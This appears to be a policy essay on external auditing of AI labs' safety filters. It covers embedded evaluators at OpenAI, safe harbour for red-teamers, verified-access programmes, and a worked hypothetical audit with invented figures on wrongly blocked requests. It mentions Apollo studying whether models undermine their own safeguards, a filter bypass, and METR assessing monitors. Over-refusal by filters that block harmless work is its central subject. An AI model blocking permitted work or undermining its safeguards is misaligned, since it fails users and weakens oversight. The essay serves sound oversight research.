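OpenAI named four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, as set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company said that the initial work would focus on models during training and internal use, according to an extract in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Customers' blocked requests are therefore outside the stated focus. The terms differ between assessors:

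- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. Mowshowitz quotes its terms. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
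- **Transluce** has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests of its models. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, can request redactions, and doesn't allow published results about models that it uses only internally. Transluce can read transcripts from training and testing, but its list of agreed access doesn't include customer traffic.
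- **METR** will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement to assess its monitors. The records that Mowshowitz lists for the first of these projects come from training and testing, not from customers.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models. It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. An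 auditor of blocked requests could probably work without access to Slack, but would need the complete log and some time with the engineers who set the thresholds.

Some of these terms would suit a filter audit. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public, or "meta-transparency". With such terms, an auditor could at least tell readers if a lab refused to show it the Swahili requests its filter had blocked.

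There is also a good argument for putting the auditor inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Someone testing Claude from an ordinary account could not have found the lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters on contractors' chats, but an evaluator with access to internal records might have.

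Governments also test safeguards. Anthropic works with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic itself reported the government researchers' favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards. Its summary of the collaboration doesn't explain who may publish or redact the results, or mention giving either body blocked customer requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The paper's examples concern dangerous abilities, such as planning laboratory work, not filter mistakes.

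### Protection for independent testers

Testers who have no agreement with a lab risk being banned, and perhaps sued. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). With a legal safe harbour, a lab promises not to sue people who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. With a technical one, it also protects their accounts from suspension. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve the researchers, and anyone suspended could appeal to an independent reviewer. Longpre and colleagues argued that labs' own researcher programmes are a poor substitute because the labs choose who takes part.

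At the time, several labs promised not to sue over ordinary security research, such as finding a way into their servers. These promises mostly didn't cover tests of how a model behaves, though OpenAI's did cover some academic research on model safety. Anthropic now pays for reports of flaws in its classifiers through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, accepts reports of jailbreaks by email and gives some researchers free use of Claude. But in its summary of these programmes, Anthropic doesn't promise that independent testers will keep their accounts.

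Labs worry that attackers would claim to be researchers. This is a reasonable objection to protecting everyone who says they are testing, but it is much weaker if a university has approved the tester in advance and the lab can see which account the prompts come from.

Bug bounties can pay testers who get a dangerous answer past the filter, but a tester who shows that it blocks 2,000 harmless chemistry questions probably earns nothing, because that isn't a vulnerability. Labs could pay for both kinds of finding.

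### Verified access for professionals

Labs can avoid some over-refusal by checking who their users are. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals access to models with less restrictive filters. In October 2026 Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, while organisations can also apply for Red Team Access or Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation in the Specialized tier. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days.

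Anthropic may turn down applicants whose identity it can't confirm, whose main business isn't defensive, or who operate under laws that could force them to hand over access. It could therefore refuse a competent security firm because of where the firm operates. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic also runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals more permissive biology safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

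These programmes are useful, but they don't let anyone audit the filters. They may make the filters' mistakes harder to notice, because the specialists who are best at recognising a wrong block no longer get blocked. The people who still do are students, hobbyists and those whose applications failed.

Anthropic could still get some evidence from the programme. Members have to let Anthropic keep their data unless they have an exemption, so it could run the ordinary filter on their requests without blocking anything and report how many the filter would have blocked. Anthropic already knows who these users are and what work they do, so most of those blocks would have stopped legitimate work. It could also publish how many applications it refuses in each country.

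### One audit from start to finish

Take the hypothetical day of traffic described earlier, on which a filter blocked 40,946 of 10 million requests. The numbers below are invented too.

The auditor draws 1,000 blocked requests at random from a log that the lab can no longer change. For each one, the auditor also draws an allowed request on the same subject and in the same language. The reviewers then get all 2,000 requests in mixed order, because people who know that a filter blocked a request may assume the block was justified. They read the prompts before the answers, since an answer that stops halfway would reveal the block.

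A sample of 1,000 allowed requests is far too small to measure how many harmful requests the filter misses, so the auditor needs red-teaming results for that.

**Removing personal data.** Software replaces names, addresses and access keys, and a person checks each record. The rest of the wording stays because the experts need it.

**Labelling.** Three specialists each decide whether a request broke the lab's policy and, separately, whether it was harmful. In *CyberDualEval*, pairs of experts disagreed on 17.6% of requests when choosing between "safe" and "risky". When three experts split over two labels, two of the three pairs disagree, so at that rate they would split on about 26% of requests (17.6% × 3/2). Real blocks probably include more obvious mistakes, so suppose the specialists split on 13%, or 260 of the 2,000. They discuss those cases, but the auditor also keeps the original labels.

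**The published rates.** The auditor reports the results for the 1,000 blocked requests with 95% ranges:

| Finding | In the sample | Range for all blocks | Requests that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the lab's policy | 240 | 21% to 27% | 8,800 to 10,900 |
| All three experts called it harmful | 15 | 0.9% to 2.5% | 370 to 1,000 |
| At least one expert called it harmful | 145 | 12% to 17% | 5,100 to 6,900 |

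The filter's precision is very uncertain because the experts disagree so much. But its false positive rate is about 0.35% to 0.40% whichever experts are right, and about 0.1% when judged by the lab's own policy. Both sides could use those figures.

The auditor picks 30 of the 240 requests outside the policy as examples to publish. The choice is random, so that nobody can say they were chosen for being unusually absurd. Two people check each example for private details and dangerous content, and the lab asks the users for permission to publish. The lab can object to an example if it gives a reason. The auditor publishes the remaining examples and the number withheld for each reason.

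The lab gets 30 days to correct factual errors and write a response, which the auditor publishes unedited. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. That delay makes sense for a jailbreak, but attackers can't exploit a wrongly blocked homework question, so the lab has no good reason to delay those results for long. After the lab updates the filter, the auditor runs the 240 requests through it again and counts how many it still blocks.

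The following is a rough estimate of the work involved, based on assumed times and not on a real audit:

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the log and drawing the samples | two people for a week | 80 |
| Removing personal data | 3 minutes for each of 2,000 records | 100 |
| Labelling | three experts, 5 minutes per record | 500 |
| Discussing disagreements | three experts, 10 minutes for each of 260 records | 130 |
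| Clearing examples | two people, one hour for each of 30 examples | 60 |
| Analysis, the lab's reply and the report | | 150 |
| Total | | 1,020 |

That is about six months' work for one person, or roughly $150,000 at $150 an hour. The labelling time is the weakest assumption. If many records contained long programs and took 20 minutes each to judge, the total would rise to about 2,500 hours.

### Who checks the auditor

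An auditor chosen and paid by the lab has a reason to please it. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff.

Disclosure helps readers judge the risk, but neither disclosure nor refusing the lab's money fully removes it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides on any further access. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic accepts that there is no settled system for funding independent work.

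A better system might resemble one tested in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund. But chemical readings are easier to repeat than judgments about dual-use requests, so checks on the auditors would work less well.

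Even an honest auditor may be unable to publish enough evidence for others to check its work. In November 2026 METR published a partly redacted report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full version because it contained commercially sensitive information that could help other AI developers. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

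But an earlier episode shows that a checker with private access can still be useful. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, which had read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR concluded that "roughly two" would have told readers more, a correction no outsider could have made from the public version alone.

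A filter audit should need fewer redactions than a report on AI research, since error rates and homework questions contain few trade secrets. The auditor could state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, opens with a statement that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted, except where noted. A second auditor could relabel a random tenth of the records and publish how often the two auditors disagreed. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, believes that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access in evaluations generally.

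Cost is a more serious problem for small labs. The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its size rather than on the lab's traffic, so a start-up would pay about as much as Anthropic for equally precise results. It could sample 250 blocks instead of 1,000, which would cut the labelling to a quarter and double the width of the error bars. A finding that 24% of blocks were outside the policy would then have a range of about 19% to 30%, which is still precise enough to reveal a badly designed filter. Many small developers also use filters made by other companies, so one audit of a shared filter could cover much of the auditing for every developer that uses it.

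### Whether labs would block more or less

Labs would respond to whatever the audit measured. A lab could improve its results just by raising the filter's threshold to block less if the audit reported only wrong blocks, or by blocking more if it reported only successful attacks. Fable 5's filters have already changed in both directions, with a stricter cybersecurity filter after the June bypass and a narrower biology filter in August.

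Labs should publish both kinds of error, missed attacks and wrong blocks, for the same version of the filter on the same date. Readers would then see if a lab had improved on one measure by doing worse on the other. This would only partly balance the incentives, because a missed attack would still hurt a lab far more than a wrong block.

A lab could also block fewer requests without answering any more of them. It could train the main model to refuse the same requests, which would keep them out of the filter's log, or it could change the answer instead of blocking it. Anthropic lists "response steering technology" among its safeguards and says it may automatically modify requests that break its rules. Steering may well be better for the user than a block, but the user might not notice it, as with Fable 5's original safeguard on AI development. An auditor would therefore have to sample from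 all requests affected by the lab's safeguards, including those that led to refusals, fallbacks, rewritten prompts or steered answers.
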